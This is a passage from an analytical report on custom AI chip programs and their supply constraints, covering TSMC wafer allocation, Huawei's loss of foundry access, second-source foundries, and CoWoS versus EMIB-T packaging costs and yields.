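Meta plans a new chip about every six months. If going from RTL to tape-out takes 12 to 24 months, as Kundojjala and colleagues estimate, two to four MTIA chips must be in progress at once, though reusing dies or blocks would reduce the work. That many overlapping designs could keep Meta's own layout team busy, but Meta would have to hire the whole team before the first chip shipped, whereas a large partner can move engineers over from other customers' projects.

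The schedule also limits the damage from a bad guess about future models, because the next chip is only six months away. Meta has other ways to protect itself. According to Tom's Hardware, it agreed in February to buy millions of chips from Nvidia, which it uses to train its most advanced models, and it has held talks about using Google's TPUs. That month it also made a deal with AMD that includes semi-custom chips, a supplier's own products adapted for one buyer. 郑 reports that AMD gave Meta a warrant for up to 160 million shares, about 10% of the company, at one cent each. Those terms are far more generous than those of Marvell's warrant for Google, which has an exercise price close to the market price.

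### Microsoft and the delays to Maia

Microsoft's Maia program struggled even though the company has plenty of money and TSMC makes its chips on the same generations of technology as everyone else's. Tom's Hardware reports that Microsoft designed the first chip, Maia 100, more for image processing than for generative AI, and that it never ran AI services at scale. If so, Microsoft made its main mistake at the first stage of design, when it decided what the chip was for, and a better layout or a larger wafer order would not have helped.

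The second chip, Maia 200, reportedly arrived about six months late because OpenAI, whose models Microsoft runs, asked for design changes that made the chip unstable in simulation, and because members of the chip team left.

Each problem makes the other worse. When a customer asks for a new feature, engineers have to change the RTL and repeat many of the tests. If the changed design fails in simulation, they have to work out whether the fault is in the new logic, in old logic that the change exposed, or in the test itself. The engineers who wrote the original code can do this fastest, so their departure does the most harm at that point. Meanwhile, the layout team can't finish because the logic keeps changing.

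If competing chips double in performance every two years, a chip that is six months late loses about 16% of its performance relative to them, since $2^{-0.25} \approx 0.84$. The loss is serious but doesn't ruin the product. Microsoft put Maia 200 into service in January 2026 and has used it to run OpenAI's GPT-5.2 models and its own Copilot assistant. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said the company will keep buying chips from Nvidia and AMD.

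These accounts of the delay come from press reports, not from Microsoft. Marvell's exact role is unclear. Tom's Hardware calls it a partner on Maia, while Futurum refers to the "Maia accelerator ecosystem", which could mean supporting chips. Either way, a design partner could have provided layout engineers and proven circuits, but Microsoft would still have had to predict which models the chip would need to run three years later.

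The carmaker Tesla had even more trouble. It designed its own training chip, the D1, which TSMC made, but disbanded the team in August 2025. The lead architect left, and about 20 engineers founded a startup. A company with a single chip program depends on a small group of people who can easily find other jobs.

### OpenAI

In October 2025 OpenAI and Broadcom announced a multi-year collaboration on 10 gigawatts of custom accelerators, using 3-nanometer and 2-nanometer designs. They aimed to install the first in the second half of 2026. If each accelerator draws 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, 10 gigawatts would power about 5 million of them. That matches Kuo's highest lifetime estimate for Humufish.

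OpenAI knows its own models but has never made a chip, so it probably specifies the architecture while Broadcom does the layout and buys the wafers. Arm is also developing a general-purpose processor to work with OpenAI's accelerator, according to Tom's Hardware.

Some early reporting overstated OpenAI's commitment. Many outlets took OpenAI to be the unnamed customer behind a separate $10 billion order at Broadcom, until Broadcom's semiconductor president, Charlie Kawwas, joked that OpenAI "has not given me that PO [purchase order] yet". The order was probably for Google's Ironwood chips rather than OpenAI's chip, because the sum matches Anthropic's reported purchase of Ironwood chips and, according to a contributor to blueone's thread, Broadcom's chief executive has spoken of $21 billion in revenue from Anthropic.

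OpenAI could still have the same trouble with its chip that Microsoft had with Maia. OpenAI's researchers asked Microsoft for changes because their models were changing, and they will have the same reasons to ask Broadcom. OpenAI does have the advantage of employing both the model builders and the chip architects, as Google does, so they can discuss a change before it reaches the layout team.

### What companies take in-house first

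All five companies bring front-end design in-house first, because they know their own models better than any supplier does and front-end engineers are easier to find. blueone considers good back-end engineers harder to hire than logic designers because layout involves more physics. Another contributor to the thread, who designs high-speed circuits, says that designing the architecture is often quicker and easier than turning it into reliable silicon.

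With the 8t, Google took over the design of the compute die and began buying its own HBM, if Counterpoint Research is right. Memory is a good first component to buy directly because it is expensive, only three companies make it, and the partner's mark-up is easy to see. Buying it requires money and a purchasing department but no layout engineers. Amazon seems to have taken on more of the layout than Google, helped by a chip company it has owned for more than a decade.

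Even the most experienced buyers pay for SerDes, input/output dies and controllers, which do much the same job in every company's chip. These parts account for much of Google's agreement with Marvell.

Apple took almost everything in-house, including all the work that outside design firms had done on its first mobile chips. The contributor who had worked with eSilicon complained that design firms "are literally training their customers to do it themselves". But Apple can spread the cost of a permanent layout team over far more chips than Google can. By blueone's rough estimates, Apple needs about 300 million main processors a year, while Google received about 2.5 million TPUs in 2025.

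Mistakes also cost more on a large AI chip. The high-speed circuit designer argues that paying Broadcom's margin is far cheaper than a failed chip, which would take at least nine months to fix. Google seems to agree for at least part of its range. Broadcom disclosed the long-term agreement to supply future generations in the same month that Google announced the 8t, probably its first TPU without Broadcom.

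## Who gets advanced wafers

Most of the newest accelerators, including Nvidia's Rubin GPUs and Amazon's Trainium3, are made on TSMC's N3 process node. Many phone chips and server processors also use N3, so the companies behind all these chips compete for the same wafers. N3 made up 33% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and the newer N2 made up 8%, according to *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026). TSMC cannot meet demand for either node. In July an analyst told the company that investors assumed demand for its most advanced wafers was 30–50% above supply. Chief executive C.C. Wei declined to give a number but said the gap was "very big".

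### Why supply lags demand

In January, Wei said on TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a new factory takes two to three years to build. TSMC planned to spend $52–56 billion in 2026, but he expected this to add almost nothing to supply that year and only a little in 2027. He said the company was mainly investing for 2028 and 2029. Three months later, on the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), he added that a finished factory needs another one to two years to reach full output.

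TSMC used to stop adding capacity to a node once it reached its target and move on to the next node, but demand for AI chips changed that. The company announced three more N3 factories in April and a fourth in October, according to 张's account of the October earnings call, *台积电法说会*.

| New N3 factory | Planned start of volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona | Third quarter of 2027 |
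| Tainan, second addition | First half of 2028 |
| Japan | 2028 |

TSMC also expects to more than double its yearly N2 capacity in 2027. It is building or equipping about 20 factories at once, when four or five would be normal (张, *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压*).

Until those factories open, TSMC has to make more N3 wafers in its existing ones. It converts N5 machines to N3, shares some steps among nodes and tries to run each line faster. These measures can add a lot of output. TSMC's revenue rose from $35.9 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $46.7 billion in the third, while N3's share of wafer revenue rose from 25% to 33%. If wafers stayed the same share of total sales, N3 revenue grew by about 70% in six months. Higher prices and the sale of wafers already in progress may explain part of that. Customers had presumably ordered most of the extra output long before, leaving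 little for late buyers. In October Wei said the gap was still large, and that he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow because customers kept raising their forecasts.

Later in the decade, the limit on advanced wafers may be the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print a chip's finest layers, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, says in the 2026 podcast interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that ASML can build about 70 a year now and little more than 100 a year by 2030. An N3 wafer goes through one about 20 times. By Patel's count, the N3, N5 and memory wafers for one gigawatt of Rubin chips need about 2 million passes in total. A machine that handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time makes about 590,000 passes a year, so producing a gigawatt of chips a year takes roughly three and a half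 machines.

Patel expects ASML to become the main bottleneck by 2028 or 2029. But in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held in July, chief financial officer Wendell Huang said the company works with toolmakers well in advance and foresees no bottleneck to its own expansion. Both could be right, since TSMC could get all the machines it has planned for and still produce less than AI companies want.

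### How TSMC decides who gets what

In many markets the price would rise until some buyers gave up, but TSMC has not raised its prices nearly that far. An analyst estimated in January that its average wafer price had risen by around 20% in 2025, for the second year running, partly because customers were moving to more expensive nodes. Huang replied that in recent years higher prices had only covered inflation in TSMC's costs, and called the company's pricing "strategic, not opportunistic". In July Wei said that a sudden four- or fivefold price increase would put customers out of business. TSMC may become less restrained. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) cites supply-chain sources who heard the company assert its bargaining power more openly in October.

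Because price doesn't decide who gets wafers, TSMC has to judge which customers' forecasts to believe. Every customer has a reason to ask for too much, and Wei doesn't take the requests at face value. "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth," he said in July. The company checks whether its customers' data centers are being built, including the buildings and racks, so that its chips don't end up in storage. By October it had sent teams to inspect sites and power supplies in the United States.

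TSMC also talks directly to the cloud companies, which it calls its "customers' customers", and in January Wei said they were asking TSMC for capacity themselves. Google can therefore ask TSMC for more TPUs even when Broadcom or MediaTek places the order. Contracts are stronger evidence of demand than these conversations, and according to Patel, buyers show they are serious by signing orders they can't cancel and sometimes by paying deposits. TSMC then asks other suppliers whether the same buyer has secured memory and circuit boards.

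Patel adds that TSMC, having been through several booms and busts, prefers to allocate wafers first to products with slow, predictable growth, and then give what is left to those whose demand might collapse. Amazon orders both its Trainium accelerators and its Graviton processors on N3, and he says TSMC is much happier to give wafers to Graviton.

TSMC's statements only partly fit this. In April Wei said the company does not "pick-and-choose or play favorites" among customers, but in July he said it was working with customers to balance the wafers going to CPUs, GPUs and XPUs. For a company that orders only accelerators, favoring a type of product has much the same effect as favoring a customer. OpenAI has no processor or phone business to offer TSMC, so it depends on its partner Broadcom's standing with TSMC. Nvidia orders processors, switches and network chips as well as GPUs.

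### The contest for N3 in 2025 and 2026

Apple took most of TSMC's N3 wafers in 2025, according to Dylan Patel, and its move to N2 freed N3 capacity for AI chips. Nvidia got the largest share of that capacity. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed him, cited a SemiAnalysis forecast that Nvidia would have more than 70% of N3 capacity by 2027.

Patel says this is because Nvidia made firm commitments much earlier than Google or Amazon did. Some of its rivals' chips were also late, which made their forecasts less convincing just when Nvidia was asking for more. Early in the third quarter of 2025, Google raised its TPU orders several times in about six weeks, so abruptly that it had to explain the increase to TSMC. Much of the extra volume was for Anthropic, whose computing team included former Google employees and had seen the demand coming before Google did.

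Google's own need became obvious later, when its Nano Banana image model and Gemini 3 brought in many more users. Google went back to TSMC for more wafers. According to Patel, TSMC replied that it was sold out, could perhaps find 5–10% more for 2026, and would work on more for 2027.

Patel calls this story "the narrative I've spun myself" from data on wafer orders and data centers. Neither Google nor TSMC has confirmed the offer, but TSMC's public statements make it plausible. In January 2026 Wei said that cloud companies had told him TSMC's silicon was their bottleneck, and that for 2026 and 2027 TSMC could rely mainly on higher productivity. A foundry in that position could not have found 50% more wafers for a late customer.

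Nvidia's supply commitments rose by 63% in the three months to late October 2025, according to a call transcript from Motley Fool (2025). That was before Gemini 3 came out in November, so Nvidia had already committed heavily before Google's last request. But Google's increases in the summer came at about the same time as Nvidia's or slightly earlier.

The commitments grew from $119 billion in the spring of 2026 to $279 billion at the end of July, according to Manufacturing Dive, and reached the $390 billion disclosed in November. Shilov reports that the total is $540 billion including Nvidia's commitments to customers. For comparison, Nvidia's data-center revenue was $107.6 billion in its latest quarter.

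These totals are weak evidence about wafer orders, however. Memory accounted for more than half of the total in August. At an assumed $20,000 per wafer, the N3 wafers for 20 gigawatts of Rubin chips would cost about $22 billion, or less than 6% of $390 billion, so doubling Nvidia's wafer orders would barely change the total. The figures do confirm that Nvidia takes on risk at a larger scale than any custom-chip program has disclosed, and Patel says TSMC rewards this behavior.

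Even Nvidia can't get all the supply it wants, and its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, expects the shortage to hold the company back until at least early 2028.

### What a missing wafer costs

Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Rubin chips takes about 55,000 N3 wafers, 6,000 N5 wafers and 170,000 wafers of memory, and that the finished data center costs about $50 billion. At the same assumed price,

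$$55{,}000 \times \$20{,}000 = \$1.1\ \text{billion},$$

which is about 2% of the total. If TSMC doubled the price of N3 wafers, the data center would cost $51.1 billion instead of $50 billion.

If the price stays the same but TSMC delivers 10% fewer wafers, the buyer can fill only 0.9 gigawatts. It avoids most of the $5 billion that the last tenth would have cost, so its loss is the profit on that tenth. If a data center earns its owner just 10% more than it costs, a full gigawatt makes a profit of $5 billion, or about $91,000 for each N3 wafer. The buyer would be better off paying four times the normal price for a wafer than going without it.

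A company that sells accelerators has even more to lose from a shortage of wafers. If we assume that Nvidia receives $30 billion of the $50 billion, its 71% gross margin works out to about $387,000 of gross profit per N3 wafer. This largely explains why Nvidia accepts the risk of orders it can't cancel. A missing wafer costs it many times as much as an unneeded one, which costs $20,000 plus whatever Nvidia has spent on packaging and memory.

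Patel estimates that a gigawatt rents for roughly $10 billion a year, so a three-month delay in chip delivery costs the owner about $2.5 billion in rent, more than twice the cost of the N3 wafers.

A cloud company that runs short of its own chips can buy Nvidia GPUs instead. Patel says Google installs large numbers of them because it can't get enough TPUs made, even though TPUs suit it better. In that case, the wafer shortage costs Google the difference in price between a TPU and a GPU that does the same work. The GPU also needs wafers, but they come from Nvidia's allocation.

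Scarcity also makes good design more valuable. With a fixed allocation of 55,000 wafers, a layout that is 2% too large adds a few dollars to the cost of each chip and leaves the buyer with about 2% fewer chips, equivalent to 20 megawatts of a one-gigawatt data center. The buyer can't make up the shortfall by purchasing more wafers.

### Huawei, a designer without TSMC

Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, is an extreme example of a capable chip designer that can't get advanced wafers. In 2019 it released the Ascend 910, an AI accelerator made by TSMC. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which bars companies from sending it American technology without a license. A year later the department extended the restrictions to chips that foreign factories make from Huawei's designs with American tools or software. All advanced foundries use such tools, so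 TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020.

Huawei turned to SMIC, China's largest foundry, but the US government has restricted SMIC's access to equipment as well, and the Dutch government has not let ASML sell EUV machines to China. SMIC therefore makes Ascend chips on a 7-nanometer-class process with older machines, which use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers, compared with 13.5 for EUV. To print the finest patterns, SMIC has to expose a single layer several times. Each extra exposure takes machine time and adds a chance of misalignment. In December 2025 the analysis firm TechInsights found a newer SMIC process in a Huawei phone chip, but judged it well behind the 5-nanometer processes of TSMC and Samsung.

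Estimates of SMIC's yield come from unnamed sources. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2025 that about 40% of Huawei's latest AI chips worked, up from 20% a year earlier. If that is the yield for individual dies, each good die requires making 2.5 on average. The Ascend 910C uses two good dies, so each chip requires making five, before any losses in packaging.

Estimates of Huawei's output vary widely. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In September *Bloomberg* reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, and up to 1.6 million dies for all its Ascend chips. At two dies per chip, 1.6 million dies would make 800,000 chips, about a third of the 2.5 million TPUs that blueone estimates Google received in 2025. Huawei would also be using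 an older process.

Some of Huawei's dies came from TSMC rather than SMIC. In 2024 investigators found TSMC silicon in an Ascend accelerator, and TSMC cut off Sophgo, the Chinese design company that had ordered it. Outside analysts estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2 million dies this way, so Huawei's recent shipments may overstate what SMIC can make. In January 2025 the US government tightened the rules for foundries, which must now presume that an advanced chip falls under export controls unless they can show otherwise.

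Huawei has made up for some of this by linking many chips into one system, the CloudMatrix 384, which connects 384 of its 910C chips optically. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that the system had about 1.7 times the peak throughput of Nvidia's 72-GPU Blackwell system but used about four times as much power. More chips and electricity can compensate for a less advanced manufacturing process where both are available, but Huawei struggles to make the hundreds of chips each system needs.

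Google and Amazon are in a much better position than Huawei, which lost the foundry and the tools together. A late TSMC customer still gets wafers on the world's best process, but fewer than it asked for. Huawei kept its designers but has spent six years trying to replace one supplier, which shows that a shortage of foundry capacity is harder to fix than a shortage of designers.

### Samsung and Intel as second sources

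Outside China, only Samsung and Intel offer anything close to TSMC's newest nodes. Wei plays down the threat from these rivals. In July he said, quoting a customer, that choosing a foundry is "not buying milk from 7-Eleven". In January he said that designers need two or three years to learn to use a new process fully, and then one or two more to bring a product to volume production. He has an obvious interest in discouraging customers from leaving, but switching foundries does require a new cell library and a new layout, which supports his point.

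The cost of a second layout is a smaller obstacle than the time it takes. Suppose the layout, with its masks and test chips, costs $200 million. If each extra N3-class wafer is worth $91,000 in profit, as in the example above, the buyer recovers the cost after about 2,200 wafers, or 4% of what a gigawatt needs. A less advanced process or a poor yield would raise the number of wafers required, but the yield would have to be very poor to make the extra wafers worthless.

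Samsung has the better record with outside customers. It made Nvidia's 2020 gaming GPUs, while TSMC made the data-center GPU of the same generation. Nvidia returned to TSMC for its next gaming chips. A designer can therefore split its products between two foundries, though Nvidia kept its most valuable product at TSMC.

In July 2025 Samsung disclosed a $16.5 billion contract running to the end of 2033, and Elon Musk identified the customer as Tesla. Samsung is to make Tesla's AI6 chip at its new factory in Taylor, Texas. The contract is the strongest evidence that a large AI customer will trust Samsung with an important design. But it averages only about $2 billion a year, and TSMC took in more than 20 times that in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Musk has said that Tesla may buy much more.

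Other AI companies are at an earlier stage. Anthropic has reportedly held talks with Samsung, and Google may use Samsung for part of the Icefish TPU from 2028. If Wei's timetable is roughly right, neither project would relieve the shortage in 2026 or 2027. Samsung also reportedly has too few layout engineers, which could slow both projects.

Intel is further behind. It began volume production on its most advanced process, 18A, in 2025, mainly for its own laptop processors. The US government has taken a stake of about 10% in Intel and Nvidia has invested $5 billion, but Nvidia's investment did not include an order for GPU wafers. Google's large reported booking with Intel is for packaging. Marvell's reported networking chip for Humufish would be a sensible way to try out 18A, because a faulty networking chip would do less damage than a faulty compute die. Intel itself still buys wafers from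 TSMC, but Wei calls it a "formidable" competitor.

In April, an analyst suggested that customers were looking elsewhere mostly because TSMC was full. Wei did not dispute this and replied that new factories take time. If that is the customers' reason, Samsung and Intel have their best chance to win them before TSMC's new N3 factories reach full output, probably in 2028 or 2029. By October, TSMC was looking for capacity outside its own factories. Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX have started a project called Terafab to build a chip factory, and Wei said TSMC was discussing whether it could use some of the capacity if TSMC ran the plant.

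## Packaging and memory

A company that has secured wafers still needs a factory to join the dies to memory, and both packaging and memory are in short supply. Google has reportedly made more progress in finding an alternative to TSMC for packaging than for any other manufacturing step.

### Why large accelerators use several dies

A printing machine can expose 858 square millimeters at once. Engineers call this area a reticle, which is also another name for the mask. A logic die normally has to fit inside one reticle because its finest wires can't reliably continue from one exposure into the next.

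Even without this limit, yield would be a reason to use smaller dies. With 0.1 flaws per square centimeter, the simple yield model from the discussion of foundry management predicts a yield of 45% for a die of 8 square centimeters and only 20% for one of 16. A designer who wants 16 square centimeters of logic can therefore use 45% of the silicon instead of 20% by making dies of 8 square centimeters, testing them and joining two good ones.

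### Why HBM sits beside them

HBM is fast because it has a very large number of connections, each running at a moderate speed. An HBM4 stack has 2,048 data connections, twice as many as HBM3. At 16 gigabits per second each, they carry

$$\frac{2{,}048 \times 16}{8} = 4{,}096\ \text{gigabytes per second}.$$

Sending that much data across a circuit board would take about 146 SerDes lanes at 224 gigabits per second, and eight stacks would need almost 1,200. No accelerator has room for that many along its edges. Wires inside a package can be only a few millimeters long, so they need much simpler circuits. They are 6.5 millimeters long in a standard HBM layout that Marvell presented in 2026 (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026, *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects*).

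It is hard to fit thousands of wires into the narrow gap between two dies. The wiring in an ordinary package substrate is too coarse, so packaging engineers add a layer or a small piece of material with finer wiring.

### Four ways to join dies

In CoWoS-S, the oldest version of TSMC's method, that layer is an interposer, a slab of silicon that carries wires but no logic. The compute dies and HBM sit on the interposer, which sits on the substrate. TSMC's *CoWoS®* gives a maximum interposer size of 3.3 reticles, or about 2,700 square millimeters. Two compute dies of 800 square millimeters each and eight HBM stacks, assuming 120 square millimeters per stack, would cover 2,560 square millimeters and leave almost no space between them. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs have about that much silicon, so they needed a larger layer.

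CoWoS-L replaces most of the silicon slab with layers of polymer and copper. Small silicon bridges inside those layers provide the densest connections, and the rest of the interposer carries the longer, less dense ones. TSMC has made CoWoS-L packages in volume since 2024, starting at 3.5 reticles. It now makes 5.5-reticle packages, with a yield it says is above 98%, and plans 9.5 reticles for 2027 and 14 for 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap*.

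Intel's EMIB (embedded multi-die interconnect bridge) connects neighboring dies through bridges set into the substrate under their edges, rather than through an interposer. In the original version, which Intel has mass-produced since 2017, power has to travel around each bridge. EMIB-T adds vertical wires through the bridge, so power can come straight up from below. Intel says this cuts the voltage drop by 68–80%, which matters for HBM4 because it draws more current than earlier memory.

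EMIB-T is weaker than CoWoS-L at long connections. A signal between non-adjacent dies has to use the substrate's coarse wiring or cross several bridges, whereas CoWoS-L offers finer wiring across the whole package (Tom's Hardware's *Intel's EMIB packaging gains traction*). Ahmad and colleagues also consider Intel behind TSMC in building capacitors and voltage regulators into the package.

3D stacking puts one die on top of another and bonds their copper contacts directly. The connections are shorter and denser than in any side-by-side arrangement, but heat from the lower die has to escape through the upper one, and power has to reach both. Many designers therefore put memory in the lower die instead of more arithmetic circuits, as AMD does in some processors. A stack still has to sit next to HBM, so stacking supplements the other packaging methods. TSMC plans to put up to 24 stacked compute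 dies on a single CoWoS interposer in 2029.

| | Structure | Largest size | Packaging cost | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS-S | Dies on a silicon interposer | 3.3 reticles | High for its size, because the whole interposer is silicon | In production since 2012 |
| CoWoS-L | Dies on a polymer interposer with silicon bridges | 5.5 reticles now, 14 planned for 2028 | $900–1,000 for a chip like Nvidia's Rubin (estimated) | In production since 2024 |
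| EMIB-T | Silicon bridges in the substrate, no interposer | About 9 reticles now, over 12 planned for 2028 | From the low hundreds of dollars to about $1,000 (estimated) | First batches in late 2026 |
| 3D stacking | Dies bonded on top of each other | About one reticle per die | Comes on top of CoWoS or EMIB | In production, mostly with memory in one layer |

The sizes in the table are not directly comparable. GeekRadar's *Intel’s 120 mm AI package makes room for memory from three suppliers* (2026) explains that TSMC counts the area of the interposer, including the gaps between dies, while Intel counts the silicon that the package holds. An interposer for nine reticles of silicon would have to be larger than nine reticles. Analysts add a third measure, the area of the whole package. Ahmad and colleagues put Intel's experimental package, 240 millimeters on a side, at roughly 67 reticles.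 Intel counts "more than 40" for a package of that size, according to 李 (2026), *英特尔称已完成三大HBM厂商认证，9倍光罩封装启动生产*.

### Which method is cheaper

Large interposers waste silicon because wafers are round. A 300-millimeter wafer holds about ten square interposers the size of 5.5 reticles, but only three the size of 14. Small bridges fit together with little waste. Intel's *Accelerating AI and HPC with advanced process and packaging technologies* (2025) claims that bridges use 90% of a wafer and eight-reticle interposers use 60%. Intel is promoting its own product, but the counts above give similar figures for interposers, about 67% at 5.5 reticles and 51% at 14.

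The cost estimates are much less certain. Bernstein analysts put EMIB packaging in the low hundreds of dollars per chip and CoWoS at $900–1,000 for a chip like Rubin (Tom's Hardware, *Intel's EMIB-T heads for fab rollout this year*). But *Could Google's Next TPU Shift Back to TSMC?*, an industry column posted by Nenni, cites Bernstein's estimate that a million EMIB-T chips would bring Intel close to $1 billion, or nearly $1,000 each. The lower figure may be Intel's cost and the higher one its price, or the lower one may describe the simpler EMIB, which lacks EMIB-T's vertical wires. Google's savings depend on Intel's price, and at $1,000 per chip Google would save nothing on packaging.

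### Who gets CoWoS capacity

James puts Nvidia at about 60% of CoWoS demand in 2026 and Broadcom and AMD together at 26%, usually split into 15% for Broadcom and 11% for AMD. He doesn't say who made the estimate. Broadcom's share includes most TPUs and its chips for other customers. The remaining 14% is for Amazon, MediaTek, Marvell and everyone else.

These estimates are for shares of wafers, so they don't translate directly into numbers of chips. A company that moves from a 5.5-reticle interposer to a 14-reticle one gets three packages from each wafer instead of ten. Nvidia's packages are among the largest, so its share of finished accelerators is probably below 60%.

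More recent reporting gives the same ranking but no percentages. In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) cited supply-chain sources who said that Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced wafers and packaging. Amazon had gained some N3 wafers, but CoWoS was still in short supply.

TSMC plans to raise CoWoS capacity by more than 60% by 2027, according to TrendForce's *Intel’s EMIB Reportedly Gains Traction at Google, Meta* (2026). TSMC's chief financial officer expects advanced packaging to bring in just over 10% of the company's revenue in 2026. Packaging and wafers both cost little compared with the finished systems, which can't ship without them.

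### What Google ordered from Intel

In June 2026, *The Information* reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that Google had placed an order with Intel for more than 3 million TPUs in 2028. Accounts differ on what Intel will do. James uses "packaging" in his headline but writes in the article that Intel will "build" the chips. Telecompaper's *Google taps Intel to supply 3 million tensor processors in 2028* says Intel will supply them, and ServerNews' *Google заказала у Intel изготовление 3 млн TPU* (2026) says Intel will manufacture them.

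The order is almost certainly for packaging. Google placed it after testing Intel's packaging for months, and Kuo and JPMorgan both say TSMC makes the main die of the TPU in question. Intel would receive finished dies from TSMC and HBM from a memory maker, and join them on a substrate. Intel might make only one piece of the silicon itself, Marvell's reported networking chip. Google and Intel had not confirmed the order when these articles appeared. James's account doesn't name the chip, but the date and quantity both fit Humufish.

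According to 龙 in *SemiAnalysis：谷歌下一代TPU将采用英特尔EMIB-T封装*, SemiAnalysis also said in July that Humufish would use EMIB-T instead of CoWoS. It stressed that the reticle does not limit EMIB and that Google would gain a second supplier. Tom's Hardware disputes the first point because TSMC designed CoWoS-L to get around the same limit, and considers better power delivery a possible reason for the choice. An independent analyst quoted by 龙 suggests that Humufish mainly runs trained models and agents, whose data follows more predictable routes, so Google would gain little from fine wiring across the whole package.

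Limited capacity is the most convincing explanation for Google's move away from TSMC's packaging. TSMC's CoWoS packaging is sold out through 2027, according to James, and Nvidia books its share years ahead. If Google had stayed, it would have had to fit millions of large packages into the capacity Nvidia left over.

Google still depends on TSMC for the dies. Kuo wrote in May that TSMC had not yet decided how many wafers to set aside for Humufish and was first trying to estimate how many packages Intel could finish. He also said that TSMC still wanted the packaging work but was unlikely to get it, and that Google intended this.

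TSMC has responded with plans for larger packages. Its earlier plans stopped at 9.5 reticles, and according to the column that Nenni posted, many in the industry believe TSMC lost the TPU order because of this limit. TSMC added the 14-reticle version to its plans in April 2026 and has reportedly sped up the work since. But that version is planned for 2028, and mass production of Humufish is apparently due in the first quarter of that year. For TSMC to package Humufish, it would have to be ready at the very start of 2028, and Google would have to redesign the package, so TSMC has a better chance of winning a later TPU.

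Intel needs the order far more than TSMC does. At Bernstein's rate of almost $1 billion per million chips, 3 million TPUs would bring Intel nearly $3 billion. Intel's foundry division earned $174 million from outside customers in the first quarter of 2026.

### What a few points of yield are worth

Suppose the dies and memory in each package cost $6,000, an assumed figure, and that a failed package is a total loss. The parts for each working package then cost

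$$\frac{\$6{,}000}{0.98} \approx \$6{,}122 \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{\$6{,}000}{0.90} \approx \$6{,}667.$$

The gap is about $544 per package, or $1.6 billion for 3 million packages. To get 3 million working TPUs at a 90% yield, Google would need about 272,000 more sets of dies and memory than at 98%. If it couldn't get them, it would have about 245,000 fewer TPUs.

Whether Google saves money with Intel's EMIB-T depends as much on the package's price as on its yield. If CoWoS costs $950 and yields 98%, each working chip costs about $7,092 in parts and packaging. If EMIB-T costs $300, it needs a yield of only 89% to match that cost, so even a 90% yield would save Google a little money. If EMIB-T costs $1,000, it needs a yield of almost 99%.

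The cost of a fault also depends on when it occurs. If Intel finds a bad substrate before attaching the dies, it loses only the substrate. Assuming each substrate costs $300, a 70% substrate yield would add about $129 to the cost of each good one, much less than the $544 from failures during assembly. A poor substrate yield does more harm by limiting output, and Kuo warned in May that Humufish's volume would depend on substrates as well as on EMIB-T.

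### What the companies have disclosed about yield

The 90% yield that Kuo reported in May came from validation tests, when parts of the Humufish design were still unsettled. On MediaTek's summer earnings call, Liu said the EMIB process for the company's second accelerator had reached a "very good yield level" but didn't give a number.

Reports in October were less encouraging. Analyst Jeff Pu said that low substrate yields and design changes had delayed work on one of the TPU's main dies by about three weeks, which also meant changes to MediaTek's part of the chip (格隆汇, *供应链调查：谷歌TPU v9进度略有延迟*, 2026). In *Microsoft Maia 300 leads 2nm race, TSMC's US strategy shifts*, Chang (2026) also described yield as a challenge for EMIB-T.

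On December 4 Intel said it had started making the first batches of a nine-reticle EMIB-T package, about 120 millimeters on a side, and would increase production in 2027. Lee Seok-hee, who runs Intel's advanced packaging, said the substrate yield was above the company's year-end target, according to 권 (2026), in *인텔 "메모리 3사 HBM 검증 완료"…2027년 'EMIB-T' 본격 양산*. Intel published neither the target nor the yield, and substrate yield doesn't measure how many packages survive assembly.

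The first customer is probably not Google, or at least not for Humufish. Intel said the customer had already taped out its design, while Pu and EconoTimes both put the tape-out of Google's chip in January 2027. The customer could also be Microsoft, which in November became the first company to commit publicly to EMIB (Shilov (2026), in *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer*) but has not said which chip will use it.

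Large packages are hard to make because their materials expand by different amounts when heated, which bends the package and moves some of its tiny contacts out of line. Intel's package has 2.25 times the area of earlier 80-millimeter packages, and Ahmad and colleagues saw severe warping in a sample of the 240-millimeter version. Nvidia also lost early Blackwell chips to warping, reportedly because the parts of TSMC's CoWoS-L package expanded at different rates, and had to find a fix. Experience with smaller packages did not prevent that problem, so Intel's long record with ordinary EMIB is only moderately reassuring about EMIB-T.

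If Intel falls behind, Google can fall back on CoWoS, but it would be requesting capacity late. Intel is spending about $2.7 billion on packaging equipment in Malaysia in 2027 and 2028, which should raise output but can't fix a poor yield.

### Memory as a separate limit

More packaging capacity doesn't help a buyer that has no HBM. Dylan Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Rubin chips needs about three memory wafers for every N3 wafer. Only SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM. James cites Counterpoint Research's estimate that SK hynix had 57% of HBM revenue in late 2025, and a UBS forecast that it would supply about 70% of the HBM4 for Rubin.

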